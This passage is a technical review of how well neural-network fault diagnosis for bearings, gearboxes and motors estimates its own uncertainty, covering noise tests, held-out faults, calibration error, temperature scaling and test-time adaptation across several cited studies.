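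The network did worse in the sensor-failure test, where recall for the disturbed class was 45.33%, with 164 segments misread. The network recognised all 300 healthy segments, but the precision of the healthy class was 69.61%, so it must have classified $300/0.6961\approx431$ segments as healthy, of which 131 were faulty. The only other misread segments were 15 from the largest ball fault, so at least 116 of the 131 came from the disturbed class.

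| Ball fault, 300 segments | Medium Gaussian noise | Medium sensor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 95.13% | 94.50% |
| Misread | 146 | 164 |
| Classified as healthy | 15 to 31 | 116 to 131 |
| Mean vacuity | 62% | 56% |

The two accuracies are almost equal, but the failing sensor caused nearly four times as many missed faults, at minimum. The Gaussian noise mostly made the network confuse this ball fault with an inner-race fault, which would still have led to an inspection. Zhou, Chen and colleagues note that most of the errors in the sensor-failure test were faults classified as healthy, and warn that overlooking such a fault could lead to severe failure.

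The experiments were repeated on the XJTU-SY bearings. With medium Gaussian noise in the inner-race class, the reported accuracy was 96.67%. The network misclassified 59 of the 300 noisy inner-race segments. The healthy class's figures show that 47 of those 59 were classified as healthy, so the network missed the fault in about one noisy segment in six.

### Why rising vacuity doesn't prove calibration

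Vacuity rose with every increase in noise. The misclassified segments that Zhou, Chen and colleagues show individually had vacuities of 71% to 80%. An operator could treat such a rise as a signal to check the sensor, but an alarm would also flag some correctly classified segments with high vacuity, including one at 67%.

Uncertainty should rise with noise, but calibration also requires it to rise by the right amount. The averages for Gaussian noise allow a rough check. With ten classes, the mean vacuity of 35% under slight noise limits average confidence to 69%. The network classified about 81% of those segments correctly, so it was underconfident by at least 12 percentage points. Under strong noise, average confidence was at most 40% and about 23% of the segments were classified correctly. The network may have been overconfident in that case, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm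 it.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. The next table gives the shares of misread segments as ranges because a few of the errors could belong to clean segments. The ranges assume that at most 19 errors do, the number found in the clean test.

| Disturbed class | Disturbance | Mean vacuity | Segments misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | medium Gaussian noise | 25% | 0 to 2% |
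| Ball fault, 0.007 inches | slight sensor failure | 23% | 95 to 100% |
| Outer-race fault, 0.021 inches | medium Gaussian noise | 60% | 28 to 34% |
| Outer-race fault, 0.007 inches | medium Gaussian noise | 63% | 89 to 95% |

A mean vacuity of about 25% went with almost no errors in one class and almost nothing but errors in another. An alarm set at 30% would have missed many of the misread ball faults. (The second row needs some caution. Zhou, Chen and colleagues give the intensity of slight sensor failure as 0, which should leave the signal unchanged, but the results differ from those on clean data. Either the figure is a misprint or the software altered the signal in some other way.)

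Similar vacuity also corresponded to different error rates on different datasets. Mean vacuity was 37% under strong Gaussian noise on the XJTU-SY bearings and about the same under slight noise on the Case Western data. But the network misclassified about 43% of the noisy segments from XJTU-SY, compared with 19% of those from Case Western. This is another reason to choose the alarm threshold separately for each trained network.

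An operator may still inspect a faulty machine that the network classifies as healthy. At a vacuity of 56%, the nine fault classes together have a probability of at least 50%, so an operator who inspects whenever the probability of a fault reaches 1% would open the machine even if "healthy" is the most probable single class. But if one machine in 1,000 is faulty, correcting for the base rate reduces that 50% to about 0.01%, and the operator would then depend on the vacuity alarm. Whether the alarm catches these faults depends on the vacuity of the faulty segments that the network classified as healthy, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues report only the average vacuity for the whole class.

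### Reliability diagrams for an evidential GRU network

A related evidential network uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a signal in order and carry information from one step to the next. Its developers added noise with up to ten times the signal's power (−10 dB). They also drew reliability diagrams, which compared confidence with accuracy across 20 bins of test segments, for the evidential network and an ordinary GRU network. On both the Case Western and XJTU-SY data, the evidential network's confidence was closer to its accuracy, while the ordinary network tended to be overconfident.

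This is better evidence of calibration than a rise in vacuity, because the diagram would show a gap if the network became uncertain by the wrong amount. But the diagrams pool all classes, so they don't show how often a confident "healthy" diagnosis is wrong. The network may also have been trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on. The developers' procedure removes noise from the recordings and then divides them at random into training and test segments, and they may have split the untreated noisy recordings in the same way.

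The accuracy figures need the same correction as before. At −10 dB, the reported accuracy on the Case Western data is 98.15%, with a mean vacuity of 10%. This accuracy is an average over ten yes-or-no questions, so the 1.85% error corresponds to about $10\times1.85\%/2\approx9.3\%$ of segments being misclassified. The average F1 score of 90.8% is consistent with that rate.

### Calibration at an unfamiliar load

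Liu and colleagues report calibration error separately for each load. They trained networks on data from a gearbox with loads of up to 15 newton-metres and a motor with loads of up to 30 newton-metres, then tested them at three fixed loads. The speed stayed constant. They separated the training and test signals before cutting them into segments, but all the data for each machine came from one rig.

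Each test starts with a healthy machine, and a fault sets in halfway through. The load changes after each third of the test, so the first load has only healthy segments, the second has half of each, and the third has only faulty ones. These are results for networks that don't adapt during the test:

| Machine | Load (newton-metres) | Segments | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 20, above the training range | healthy | 73.5% | 0.145 |
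| Gearbox | 15, the top of the range | healthy, then gear wear | 70.0% | 0.053 |
| Gearbox | 5, within the range | gear wear | 99.6% | 0.008 |
| Motor | 40, above the training range | healthy, then voltage unbalance | 37.1% | 0.545 |
| Motor | 15, within the range | voltage unbalance | 100% | 0.000 |

Voltage unbalance means the three phases of the motor's supply have unequal voltages. At a familiar load, the network recognised this fault every time and its ECE was zero to three decimal places. At 40 newton-metres, it was wrong on most segments. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 92%. A calibration test at the familiar load would not have revealed this failure.

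The network probably misclassified a larger share of the voltage-unbalance segments than its overall accuracy of 37.1% suggests. In another test at the same load, where the fault was an off-centre rotor, its accuracy was 84.3%. The healthy half of the data should be the same in both tests. Even if the network recognised every segment with the off-centre rotor, it must have recognised at least 68.6% of the healthy segments to reach 84.3% overall. With the same result on the healthy segments in the first test, it can have classified at most 5.6% of the voltage-unbalance segments correctly. The published figures don't show how many of the others it classified as healthy.

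On the gearbox, by contrast, accuracy fell to 70% at the top of the training range while the ECE was only 0.053, so confidence had fallen nearly as much as accuracy. At 20 newton-metres the network was right slightly more often, but its ECE was almost three times as high. Every segment at that load was healthy, so all the errors were false alarms. The mix of healthy and faulty segments changes with the load, so these tests can't isolate the effect of load on calibration. Recording every condition at every load would solve this. Liu and colleagues' own method, which adapts the network to new data as the machine runs, lowered the ECE in the 40 newton-metre test from 0.545 to 0.228.

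### Spotting errors at an unfamiliar speed

An unfamiliar speed can also affect how well confidence ranks right diagnoses above wrong ones. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, using the HUST motor dataset, which is separate from the two HUST bearing sets. It contains vibration and sound recordings of a motor in six health states, under four operating conditions with speeds between 5 and 30 revolutions per second. They compared ordinary training with eight methods meant to help a network work in new conditions. None of the methods was designed to improve uncertainty estimates, so the results are limited evidence about Bayesian or evidential networks.

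The networks trained under one condition and then diagnosed the motor under another. Accuracy was between 45% and 63%, although a network trained on the second condition reached 99.8%. The benchmark measures error detection by the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. By the usual convention in error detection, right answers are the positives, though Dong and colleagues don't spell this out. The engineer then sets a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, and the measure is the share of wrong answers that also get through. Here are four of the nine methods:

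| Training method | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC, own errors | AUROC, new faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.1% | 87.7% | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| SimMMDG | 51.3% | 90.0% | 60.2% | 81.4% |
| GMP | 58.7% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| MBCD | 63.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 73.2% |

Eight of the nine methods accepted at least 79% of the wrong diagnoses. With SimMMDG, about 93% of all diagnoses would pass the threshold, and 47% of those would be wrong. Without a threshold, 49% would be wrong, so reviewing the least confident 7% would hardly help. With MBCD, the best method on this test, 29% of the accepted diagnoses would still be wrong.

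MBCD's good result depended on the microphone. When Dong and colleagues removed the sound at test time, its accuracy fell from 63% to 16%, about the same as guessing among six states. Removing the vibration lowered it only to 53%. Ordinary training gave 45% with the sound and 46% without it. An engineer who combines several sensors should therefore repeat the confidence test with each one switched off in turn. Gaussian noise in the inputs reduced every method's accuracy to between 17% and 28%.

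Training on more operating conditions helped more than changing the method. With ordinary training, average accuracy under an unseen condition was 43% after training on one condition and 70% after training on three. Replacing ordinary training with the best other method added another 8 points. In one of the single-condition tests, accuracy ranged from 2% to 18%. Because 2% is far worse than guessing, the new condition must have made some health states consistently look like others.

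SimMMDG was the best of the nine methods at detecting health states missing from its training data and the worst at detecting its own errors. The first task is to separate new health states from known ones, and the second is to separate incorrect classifications from correct ones. Suppose a network gives 50% confidence to every segment with a new fault and 90% to every segment with a known one, whether or not it classifies the known fault correctly. Its confidence separates new faults from known ones perfectly but doesn't help find a known fault that it has classified as healthy.

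## Testing against faults the model has never seen

A network that has learned three bearing faults has no correct label for a fourth. It can at best report high uncertainty, and an operator needs to know how often it does. Engineers can't record an unknown fault in advance, so they can simulate one by leaving a known fault out of training.

### Holding one fault out

1. Choose a fault and remove all its recordings from the training and calibration data.
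2. Train the network on healthy recordings and the remaining faults.
3. Set an uncertainty threshold from the calibration bearings, using familiar conditions only.
4. Test the network on the held-out fault and on new bearings in familiar conditions. Count the held-out segments that it flags, the familiar segments that it flags wrongly, and the held-out segments that it classifies as healthy without a flag.
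5. Repeat this for every fault and report each one separately, because an average can hide a fault that the network nearly always misses.

The new bearings in step 4 matter because in most public datasets each fault comes from its own bearing, so holding out a fault also holds out its bearing. If the familiar test segments come from training bearings, a network can score well by flagging any bearing it hasn't seen before. In a plant, that network would flag every newly fitted healthy bearing.

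*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, the space launcher study, shows one way to carry out step 3. Its network learns to reproduce familiar signals, and a large reproduction error suggests an unfamiliar signal. To flag at most a share $\alpha$ of familiar windows, the engineer sorts the errors of $n$ calibration windows and uses the one at rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. With 999 windows and $\alpha=1\%$, that is the 990th smallest error. The 1% limit holds only if later windows resemble the calibration windows.

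### The Ottawa study

Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2021. At the time, they knew of no other work that used Bayesian networks to handle unfamiliar data in machine monitoring. They used the version of the Ottawa dataset with five health states. They trained their network on healthy bearings and on inner-race, outer-race and combined faults, and held out the ball faults. The network made 100 predictions for each segment, with new random weights each time.

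They set the threshold using a risk-coverage curve for known validation segments. They accepted a 3% error rate among the diagnoses the network keeps, which gave a limit of 1.005 on predictive entropy. They don't state the unit, but one of their examples has an entropy of 1.814. With four classes, entropy can't exceed 1.386 in natural logarithms, so the unit must be bits, where the maximum is 2.

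A limit of 1.005 bits is loose enough that the network would keep a diagnosis split evenly between "healthy" and one fault, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The limit can be this high because the 3% error rate is an average over the kept diagnoses, most of which are easy. Accepting only 0.5% error lowers the limit to 0.325 bits, which corresponds to a confidence of about 94% if the rest of the probability goes to one class.

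Zhou and colleagues also tried other uncertainty scores. One of them, the class-wise range, is the widest gap between the highest and lowest of the 100 probabilities for any single class. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar segments from familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar input | Predictive entropy | Class-wise range |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Ball fault | 0.895 | 0.865 |
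| Sensor with a constant offset | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| Sensor that drifts | 0.862 | 0.915 |
| Sensor with the wrong scale | 0.823 | 0.907 |
| Sensor with added noise | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The two near-perfect rows are the easy cases because random values look nothing like vibration, and the simulated sensor noise had a standard deviation equal to the signal's peak-to-peak range. The ball fault was harder, and its entropy values overlapped heavily with those of familiar segments. Entropy was still the better score for the ball fault, while the class-wise range was better for three of the four sensor faults, so an engineer who expects both kinds of fault has reason to compute both scores.

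The ball fault wasn't entirely new to the network, because the combined faults in its training data include a damaged ball. The familiar test segments also came from the same bearings as the training segments. Each segment lasted only 5 milliseconds, and at 20 shaft turns a second an outer-race fault on this rig produces about 0.4 impacts per segment, so the network may have relied partly on other features of each bearing.

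An ordinary network of the same design classified one ball-fault segment as healthy with high confidence, while the Bayesian network reported high uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues don't say how often the Bayesian network classified a ball fault as healthy without flagging it, and readers can't work this out from the diagnosis scores. Their precision measure falls when the network assigns an unknown segment to a known fault, and recall covers known faults only, so classifying a ball fault as healthy lowers neither.

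### Four models on the Case Western rig

Jalayer and colleagues, who first posted their comparison in December 2024, held out each of six Case Western classes in turn: healthy, inner-race fault, ball fault, and outer-race faults at three positions. They compared four models:

- a network with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes ten predictions per segment;
- a Bayesian network, also with ten predictions;
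- an ensemble of four networks with the same design;
- a mixed ensemble of four networks, two of each of two designs.

They flagged segments by predictive entropy and tried two thresholds. One came from Han and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis*, and needs only known classes. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the known validation entropies lie, it is

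$$\tau_1=Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

This is a common rule for spotting outliers. Jalayer and colleagues introduced the other threshold, $\tau_2$, which is the entropy that best separates known from unknown segments in the validation set, as measured by the F1 score. It was higher than $\tau_1$ in every hold-out test, so it flagged fewer segments of both kinds. These are the averages over the six tests:

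| Model | Unknown flagged, $\tau_1$ | Familiar flagged, $\tau_1$ | Unknown flagged, $\tau_2$ | Familiar flagged, $\tau_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 71.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 8.3% |
| Ensemble, one design | 93.9% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Ensemble, mixed designs | 97.5% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 1.8% |

The averages conceal large differences between the held-out classes. With $\tau_1$, the models flagged these shares of the unknown segments:

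| Held-out class | Dropout | Bayesian network | Ensemble, one design | Ensemble, mixed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner-race fault | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball fault | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer-race fault, centred | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer-race fault, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer-race fault, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

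Holding out the healthy class reveals little about missed faults, since a network trained without that class can only mistake a healthy bearing for a faulty one. The three outer-race tests are also less demanding than they look, because two other outer-race classes remain in training, and mistaking the new fault for one of those would still lead someone to open the machine. Holding out the inner-race or ball fault therefore comes closest to simulating a new kind of damage. When the ball fault was held out, dropout and the Bayesian network failed to flag about half the segments.

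Even the best model flags familiar segments too often for a single flag to trigger an alarm. A segment of 512 readings lasts 43 milliseconds, so flagging 10.3% of familiar segments means about 2.4 flags a second on a machine with no new fault. With $\tau_2$, the mixed ensemble would still produce about 25 flags a minute. A monitoring system therefore has to combine many segments before it raises an alarm. In the launcher study, a simple limit on the number of flagged windows could still produce too many false alarms about whole runs.

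### What the noise tests measured

Jalayer and colleagues then trained the models on all six classes and added noise to a fifth of the validation and test segments. They used four kinds of noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 0 and −5 dB. The next table shows their results averaged over the four kinds, again with $\tau_1$.

| Share flagged | Dropout | Bayesian network | Ensemble, one design | Ensemble, mixed designs |
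|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, 5 dB | 26% | 25% | 56% | 54% |
| Noisy, 0 dB | 47% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Noisy, −5 dB | 74% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| Clean | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |

All four models flagged more segments as the noise increased. The study's tables show this clearly, although its conclusion states the reverse. With $\tau_2$, the mixed ensemble flagged 49%, 75% and 89% of noisy segments at the three noise levels. Under slight noise, that threshold worked badly for dropout and the Bayesian network, which flagged about 35% of noisy segments but also 17% and 19% of clean ones, respectively.

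The scoring treats every noisy segment as one the model should flag, even when the model diagnoses it correctly. At 5 dB the signal still has about three times the power of the noise, so a network may classify many segments correctly. Suppose one model diagnoses 90 of 100 noisy segments correctly and flags only the ten it gets wrong, while another gets 40 right and flags all 100. The first model scores 10% and the second 100%, though an operator would much prefer the first. Jalayer and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were on noisy segments, so their results show that the models are sensitive to noise, but not whether they flagged the segments they misdiagnosed.

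### Whether ensembles are the best choice

Jalayer and colleagues conclude that ensembles, especially mixed ones, are the preferred choice. In the ball-fault test with $\tau_2$, the ensemble with one design flagged 75.7% of the ball faults, while dropout flagged 54.7%. A stricter threshold doesn't explain this gap, because the two methods flagged similar shares of familiar segments, 2.3% and 2.6%. The mixed ensemble flagged 83.8% of the ball faults and 1.1% of the familiar segments.

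The networks' designs are a more serious confound. The dropout model switches off units only right before its last layer, and the Bayesian model has random weights only in its final, fully connected layers. Neither accounts for uncertainty in the features from earlier layers, whereas each ensemble member learns its own features. Dropout throughout the network might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also has no result for a single ensemble member, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining networks and how much from the simpler design.

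The ensembles' reported speed advantage comes from making fewer predictions. They took about 5.6 seconds to process the test set, against 14 to 15 for the other two models, but they made four predictions per segment instead of ten. Each pass through the test set took roughly 1.4 to 1.5 seconds with every model.

Several features of the test also make unknown faults look easier to detect than they would be in a plant. All the data come from one rig, and the random split of overlapping segments made the models extremely sure of the familiar test segments. For the ensemble with one design, $\tau_1$ was as low as 0.0001 in three of the six tests, so a segment counted as uncertain when its confidence fell below about 99.999%. Segments from new bearings with familiar faults would probably often fall below that threshold.

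The $\tau_2$ figures have a further problem, because Jalayer and colleagues chose that threshold using validation segments from the same "unknown" class they then tested on. In practice, an engineer would have no segments from an unknown fault before it occurred. It would be fairer to hold out two faults, using one to tune the threshold and the other to test it.

The study included no evidential network, so its ranking doesn't cover that method. The ranking of the other methods also doesn't hold for every kind of signal. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) held out one class at a time from recordings of brain activity. Dropout did best on two of the three datasets, with median AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.74, and ensembles did best on the third, with 0.69. Brain signals are very different from bearing signals, but the result supports testing more than one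 method on the plant's own data. For a machine with no such data, a small ensemble remains the best-supported starting point.

### New faults at a new speed or load

A machine may develop an unknown fault while running at an unfamiliar speed or load. Both make its signals unfamiliar, but an operator needs to tell them apart because a new speed may not require a repair. *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods have made progress with unknown faults, but that their uncertainty estimates are still less accurate under unknown conditions and don't separate the different kinds of anomaly well. It proposes dividing the uncertainty more finely to distinguish them, and reports improvements on two datasets.

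When a system runs in several operating modes, a model can mistake an unknown fault for a known one even if all the modes are in the training data. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) studied this problem mainly in simulated chemical plants. Inside the network, data segments with the same fault formed a separate cluster for each operating mode. A single boundary around these clusters also encloses the empty space between them, so an unknown fault that lands there is mistaken for the known one. The paper's method gives each mode its own cluster and measures how far a new segment lies from the nearest cluster.

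Li and colleagues compared their method with six standard scores, including softmax confidence. On the larger simulation, each of the six wrongly rejected less than 2% of known segments. Li and colleagues report that these scores also accepted more than half of the unknown faults on average, although the accuracies in the same study imply a range of roughly 35% to 60%. Their own method accepted 1.3% of unknown faults and wrongly rejected 1.1% of known segments. A low false-alarm rate therefore does not show that a detector will catch new faults. Results also depended on which fault was held out. With softmax confidence, overall accuracy averaged 94% when the unknown fault was the loss of one feed and 72% when it was a fault of unspecified cause.

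*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a harder case, in which a bearing-diagnosis network trained under one operating condition must handle both a new condition and new faults. The network learns a typical point and a spread for each known class. It rejects a signal segment as unknown if the segment lies more than three spreads from the nearest typical point, or is not clearly closer to that point than to the next nearest. On the Paderborn data, the known classes were healthy bearings, inner-race damage and outer-race damage, and the unknown fault was damage to both races.

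Each method's score in the study is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on known classes and its rejection rate for unknown ones. The new method scored between 87 and 99 on seven of the eight Paderborn tests. It scored 79.7 on the remaining test, in which the radial force on the bearing rose from 400 to 1,000 newtons while speed and torque stayed the same. Six other methods scored 53 to 65 on that test. In the reverse test, where the force fell from 1,000 to 400 newtons, the new method scored 88.2.

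A combined score of 79.7 does not show how many unknown faults the network missed. The network could have rejected all the unknown faults and recognised 66% of the known segments, or recognised all the known segments and rejected 66% of the unknown faults. The study also chose its threshold for comparing the two nearest classes using results from three of its own Paderborn tests, including the unknown faults, so its scores are probably somewhat optimistic. It leaves calibration to future work.

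Another approach is to let the network adapt as the machine runs. *A test-time adaptation method using evidential deep learning* does this for changing operating conditions and uses the evidential uncertainty to detect new faults, with tests on three machinery datasets. Part of its training objective rewards confident predictions on the incoming, unlabelled data, which helps when a familiar fault appears at a new speed. But if the data contain a new fault, the same objective could make the network confident in a wrong diagnosis, so tests should check whether an unknown fault stays flagged after hours of adaptation.

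### New faults that resemble a healthy machine

A classifier will probably mislabel a new fault that resembles a known one, but someone will still open the machine. If the new fault resembles healthy running, the classifier misses it and also reports low uncertainty. The network gives "healthy" a high probability, so entropy is low. Ensemble members trained on the same recordings tend to agree, and an evidential network assigns high evidence to "healthy". Correcting for the rarity of faults lowers the fault probability further.

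Detection rates drop sharply when a fault raises the uncertainty score only slightly. Suppose the score is normally distributed across healthy segments with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 1% of them. A new fault that raises the average score by 3 is flagged 75% of the time, but one that raises it by 1 is flagged only 9% of the time. Averaging the score over 16 independent segments would raise that 9% to 95%. However, successive segments from one machine aren't independent, and a healthy machine whose scores run high would also trigger the alarm.

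*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that no training procedure can guarantee to detect all unfamiliar inputs without assumptions about what they look like. A vibration classifier, for example, cannot detect a cracked cage that leaves the vibration unchanged.

Training can also discard a difference that the signal contains. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Open-Set Recognition Methods for Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, chose unknown faults that resembled known ones. On the XJTU-SY data, outer-race and cage faults were easy to tell apart when the network trained on both, but every method separated them poorly when one was unknown, because nothing in training had pushed the two apart. Pulling each known class into a tighter cluster, which usually helps, could make this worse. In one Case Western test, an ordinary network beat the specialised ones because tightening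 the cluster of large ball faults had also drawn in the small, unknown ball faults.

Their comparison also included an evidential method, ANEDL. In a Case Western test with four unknown faults, its average accuracy across known and unknown faults was about 6 points above the ordinary network's and 7 below their own method's. These results come from fixed operating conditions and overlapping segments.

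None of these studies selects a fault because it resembles healthy running and then reports how often the model misses it. Xu and colleagues rightly include healthy running as a known class in all their Case Western tests, but they chose the unknown faults for their likeness to other faults. Jalayer and colleagues come closer with the ball fault. The Bayesian network left 53% of the ball-fault segments unflagged, dropout 45%, the mixed ensemble 7% and the single-design ensemble 1%. How many of those segments the models called healthy is unknown, so these shares are only upper limits on the missed faults. Any that the Bayesian network did call healthy had a confidence of about 99% or more, since its threshold in that test would have flagged anything lower.

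An engineer can run that test with existing recordings. The engineer first trains an ordinary network, leaving out a different fault each time, to find which held-out faults it most often classifies as healthy. The main trial uses those faults, along with the smallest damage available. The engineer then counts the held-out segments for which the operator would leave a damaged machine running, because they raise no flag and their fault probability, corrected for the base rate, is below the inspection threshold.

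## Repairing confidence after training

When a test shows that a network's confidence is wrong, the engineer may not need to train a new network. Some repairs change only the step that converts its scores to probabilities. Others continue its training in service, or replace its single diagnosis with a list of possible ones.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides every score by the same number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

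$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a two-class network gives a segment a score of 4 for "healthy" and 0 for "faulty", its confidence is 98.2%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 reduces them to 2 and 0 and the confidence to 88.1%, which raises the fault probability from 1.8% to 11.9%. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores, so the diagnosis stays the same. If the machine is faulty, the diagnosis is still wrong, but the higher fault probability may lead the operator to inspect it.

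The engineer runs the trained network on the calibration bearings and picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss. If every calibration segment had a score gap of 4 and 88.1% of the diagnoses were right, $T$ would be 2. The base-rate correction comes afterwards, and the order matters. Suppose the network was trained on equal classes but is used where one machine in 1,000 is faulty. The correction then reduces a fault probability of 98.2%, calculated without the temperature, to 5.2%. With the temperature, the probability is 88.1% before the correction and 0.7% after it. If the inspection threshold is 1%, skipping the temperature would send a technician to a machine whose fault probability is only 0.7%.

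Temperature scaling fits one temperature for all classes, and the most common class influences it most. In *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, Chen and Zeng classified photographs of welds, about one in 46 of which showed a defect. Missing a defect cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. They used the predicted probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost for each weld, with and without temperature scaling. Scaling changed the cost significantly in all eight scenarios and raised it on average. They suggest that the sound welds dominated the fit, and that small errors in the defect probability then led to costly decisions.

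Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling also lets each score affect the others. With ten classes, vector scaling fits 20 parameters and matrix scaling fits 110, instead of one. The extra parameters can correct a single badly calibrated fault class, but they also make it easier to overfit to a few calibration bearings.

### When the noise or load changes

A temperature is right only for conditions like those in the calibration data. Suppose loud noise reduces accuracy to 60% on segments that still have a score gap of 4. The correct temperature would now be about 10, but the network still uses 2 and outputs a confidence of 88.1%.

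Forest and Fink (2023), in *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis*, note that temperature, vector and matrix scaling all need labelled data from the old condition and do not account for a shift to a new one. They compared these methods with calibrated prediction with covariate shift (CPCS), which does. CPCS trains a separate classifier to tell segments recorded under the old condition from unlabelled segments recorded under the new one. If that classifier gives an old segment an 80% chance of coming from the new condition, the segment gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$ when the temperature is fitted. The temperature therefore depends mostly on the old segments that look most like the new ones. This works only if such segments exist and if similar signals still indicate the same fault under the new condition.

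Forest and Fink tested the four methods on Paderborn bearings as part of a larger training scheme. One network, the teacher, labels segments from the new condition, and a second network learns from the labels in which the teacher is confident. An overconfident teacher passes on many wrong labels, so Forest and Fink calibrated the teacher throughout training. This reduced the calibration error under the new condition and raised accuracy. CPCS and ordinary temperature scaling were the most effective. The success of ordinary temperature scaling is surprising because it ignores the shift. It probably worked because the scheme also trains the network to produce similar features under both conditions. An engineer who repairs a finished network can't count on such features.

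The temperature can also vary with the input. A small extra model estimates it from each segment's features, so a clean segment might get a temperature of 2 and a noisy one a temperature of 10. With a score gap of 4, the confidence would be 88% for the clean segment and 60% for the noisy one. *A confidence calibration method for reliable fault diagnosis* (2026) applies input-dependent temperature scaling to fault diagnosis and cites strong noise as one reason. The extra model has to learn from labelled segments with the relevant kinds of noise, and its temperatures are unreliable for any other kind. If load or speed readings are available, the engineer can instead fit one temperature per operating condition, which is easier to check.

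Some calibration methods act during training, so they require training a new network. A confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the training loss, which discourages extreme confidence. For a two-class segment, the loss is lowest at 99.995% confidence if the multiple is 0.1, and at 90% if it is 0.5. A fixed multiple is the same for clear and ambiguous segments, so Shao and colleagues adjust it for each training segment. They report better calibration on machinery than with the fixed penalty.

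In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Fault Diagnosis Under Calibration*, Lin and Li (2024) added a calibration term to the loss of a Bayesian network and separated the uncertainty due to a changed condition from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They report accurate diagnoses and calibrated uncertainty on two bearing datasets.

### Adapting while the machine runs

None of the temperature methods can correct a wrong diagnosis. Test-time adaptation is meant to do so by continuing to train the network on recordings that arrive in service. These recordings are unlabelled, so the network trains on its own diagnoses, called pseudo-labels. A wrong pseudo-label trains the network to repeat its mistake with more confidence.

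*A test-time adaptation method using evidential deep learning* reduces the influence of overconfident pseudo-labels with spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal's power is spread over its frequencies. It also keeps the evidence consistent with what the network learned earlier, so that the network doesn't forget known faults. The method rewards diagnoses for being both confident and varied, which could cause trouble on a real machine, where the correct diagnosis may be "healthy" for months. Liu and colleagues observe that a machine normally runs healthy until a fault appears, and the fault then remains until it is repaired, so an adapting network can overfit to whichever class is present.

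Their own method selects which segments to learn from. During the original training, one part of the network tries to estimate the load from the features, and the layers that produce the features learn to hide it. They never hide it completely, because load and damage affect the vibration together. In service, the method uses what remains as a check:

1. The adapting copy of the network diagnoses a batch of 256 segments.
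2. A frozen copy of the original network gives each segment a pseudo-label, a confidence and a rough load estimate, on a scale where the training loads run from 0 to 1.
3. A segment passes if the frozen copy's confidence is above 90% and its load estimate is within 0.05 of the average for the previous 50 segments.
4. The adapting copy trains on the segments that pass.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with seven other ways of adapting a network. The table shows accuracy, then ECE, for a network that doesn't adapt, their method, and two of the others. Tri-Training has an advantage because it can still use the original labelled data.

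| Method | Gearbox at 20 newton-metres, healthy | Gearbox at 15 newton-metres, healthy and then a cracked tooth | Motor at three loads, healthy and then a bearing ball fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.5%, 0.145 | 74.6%, 0.056 | 85.1%, 0.078 |
| DPLOT | 79.1%, 0.266 | 76.1%, 0.094 | 79.2%, 0.181 |
| Tri-Training | 88.2%, 0.207 | 81.0%, 0.121 | 89.9%, 0.030 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 89.1%, 0.075 | 80.4%, 0.103 | 91.9%, 0.046 |

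Higher accuracy often came with worse calibration. In the cracked-tooth test, all three adapting methods in the table were more accurate than the fixed network but had a higher ECE. On the motor, Liu and colleagues' method was more accurate than Tri-Training but less well calibrated.

Tri-Training's result on the healthy gearbox must be partly due to underconfidence about some segments, which is the less dangerous error on a healthy machine. If the method's confidence had been too high in every bin, it would have averaged $88.2\%+20.7\%=108.9\%$, which is impossible.

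Liu and colleagues also tested their two checks separately. The load check alone gave an average accuracy of 91.0% and an average ECE of 0.037 across the gearbox tests. Adding the confidence check raised accuracy to 91.8% but also raised the ECE to 0.044, possibly because training on confident segments encourages more extreme predictions. An engineer who chooses an adaptation method by accuracy alone could therefore get less reliable probabilities.

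### When a fault becomes normal

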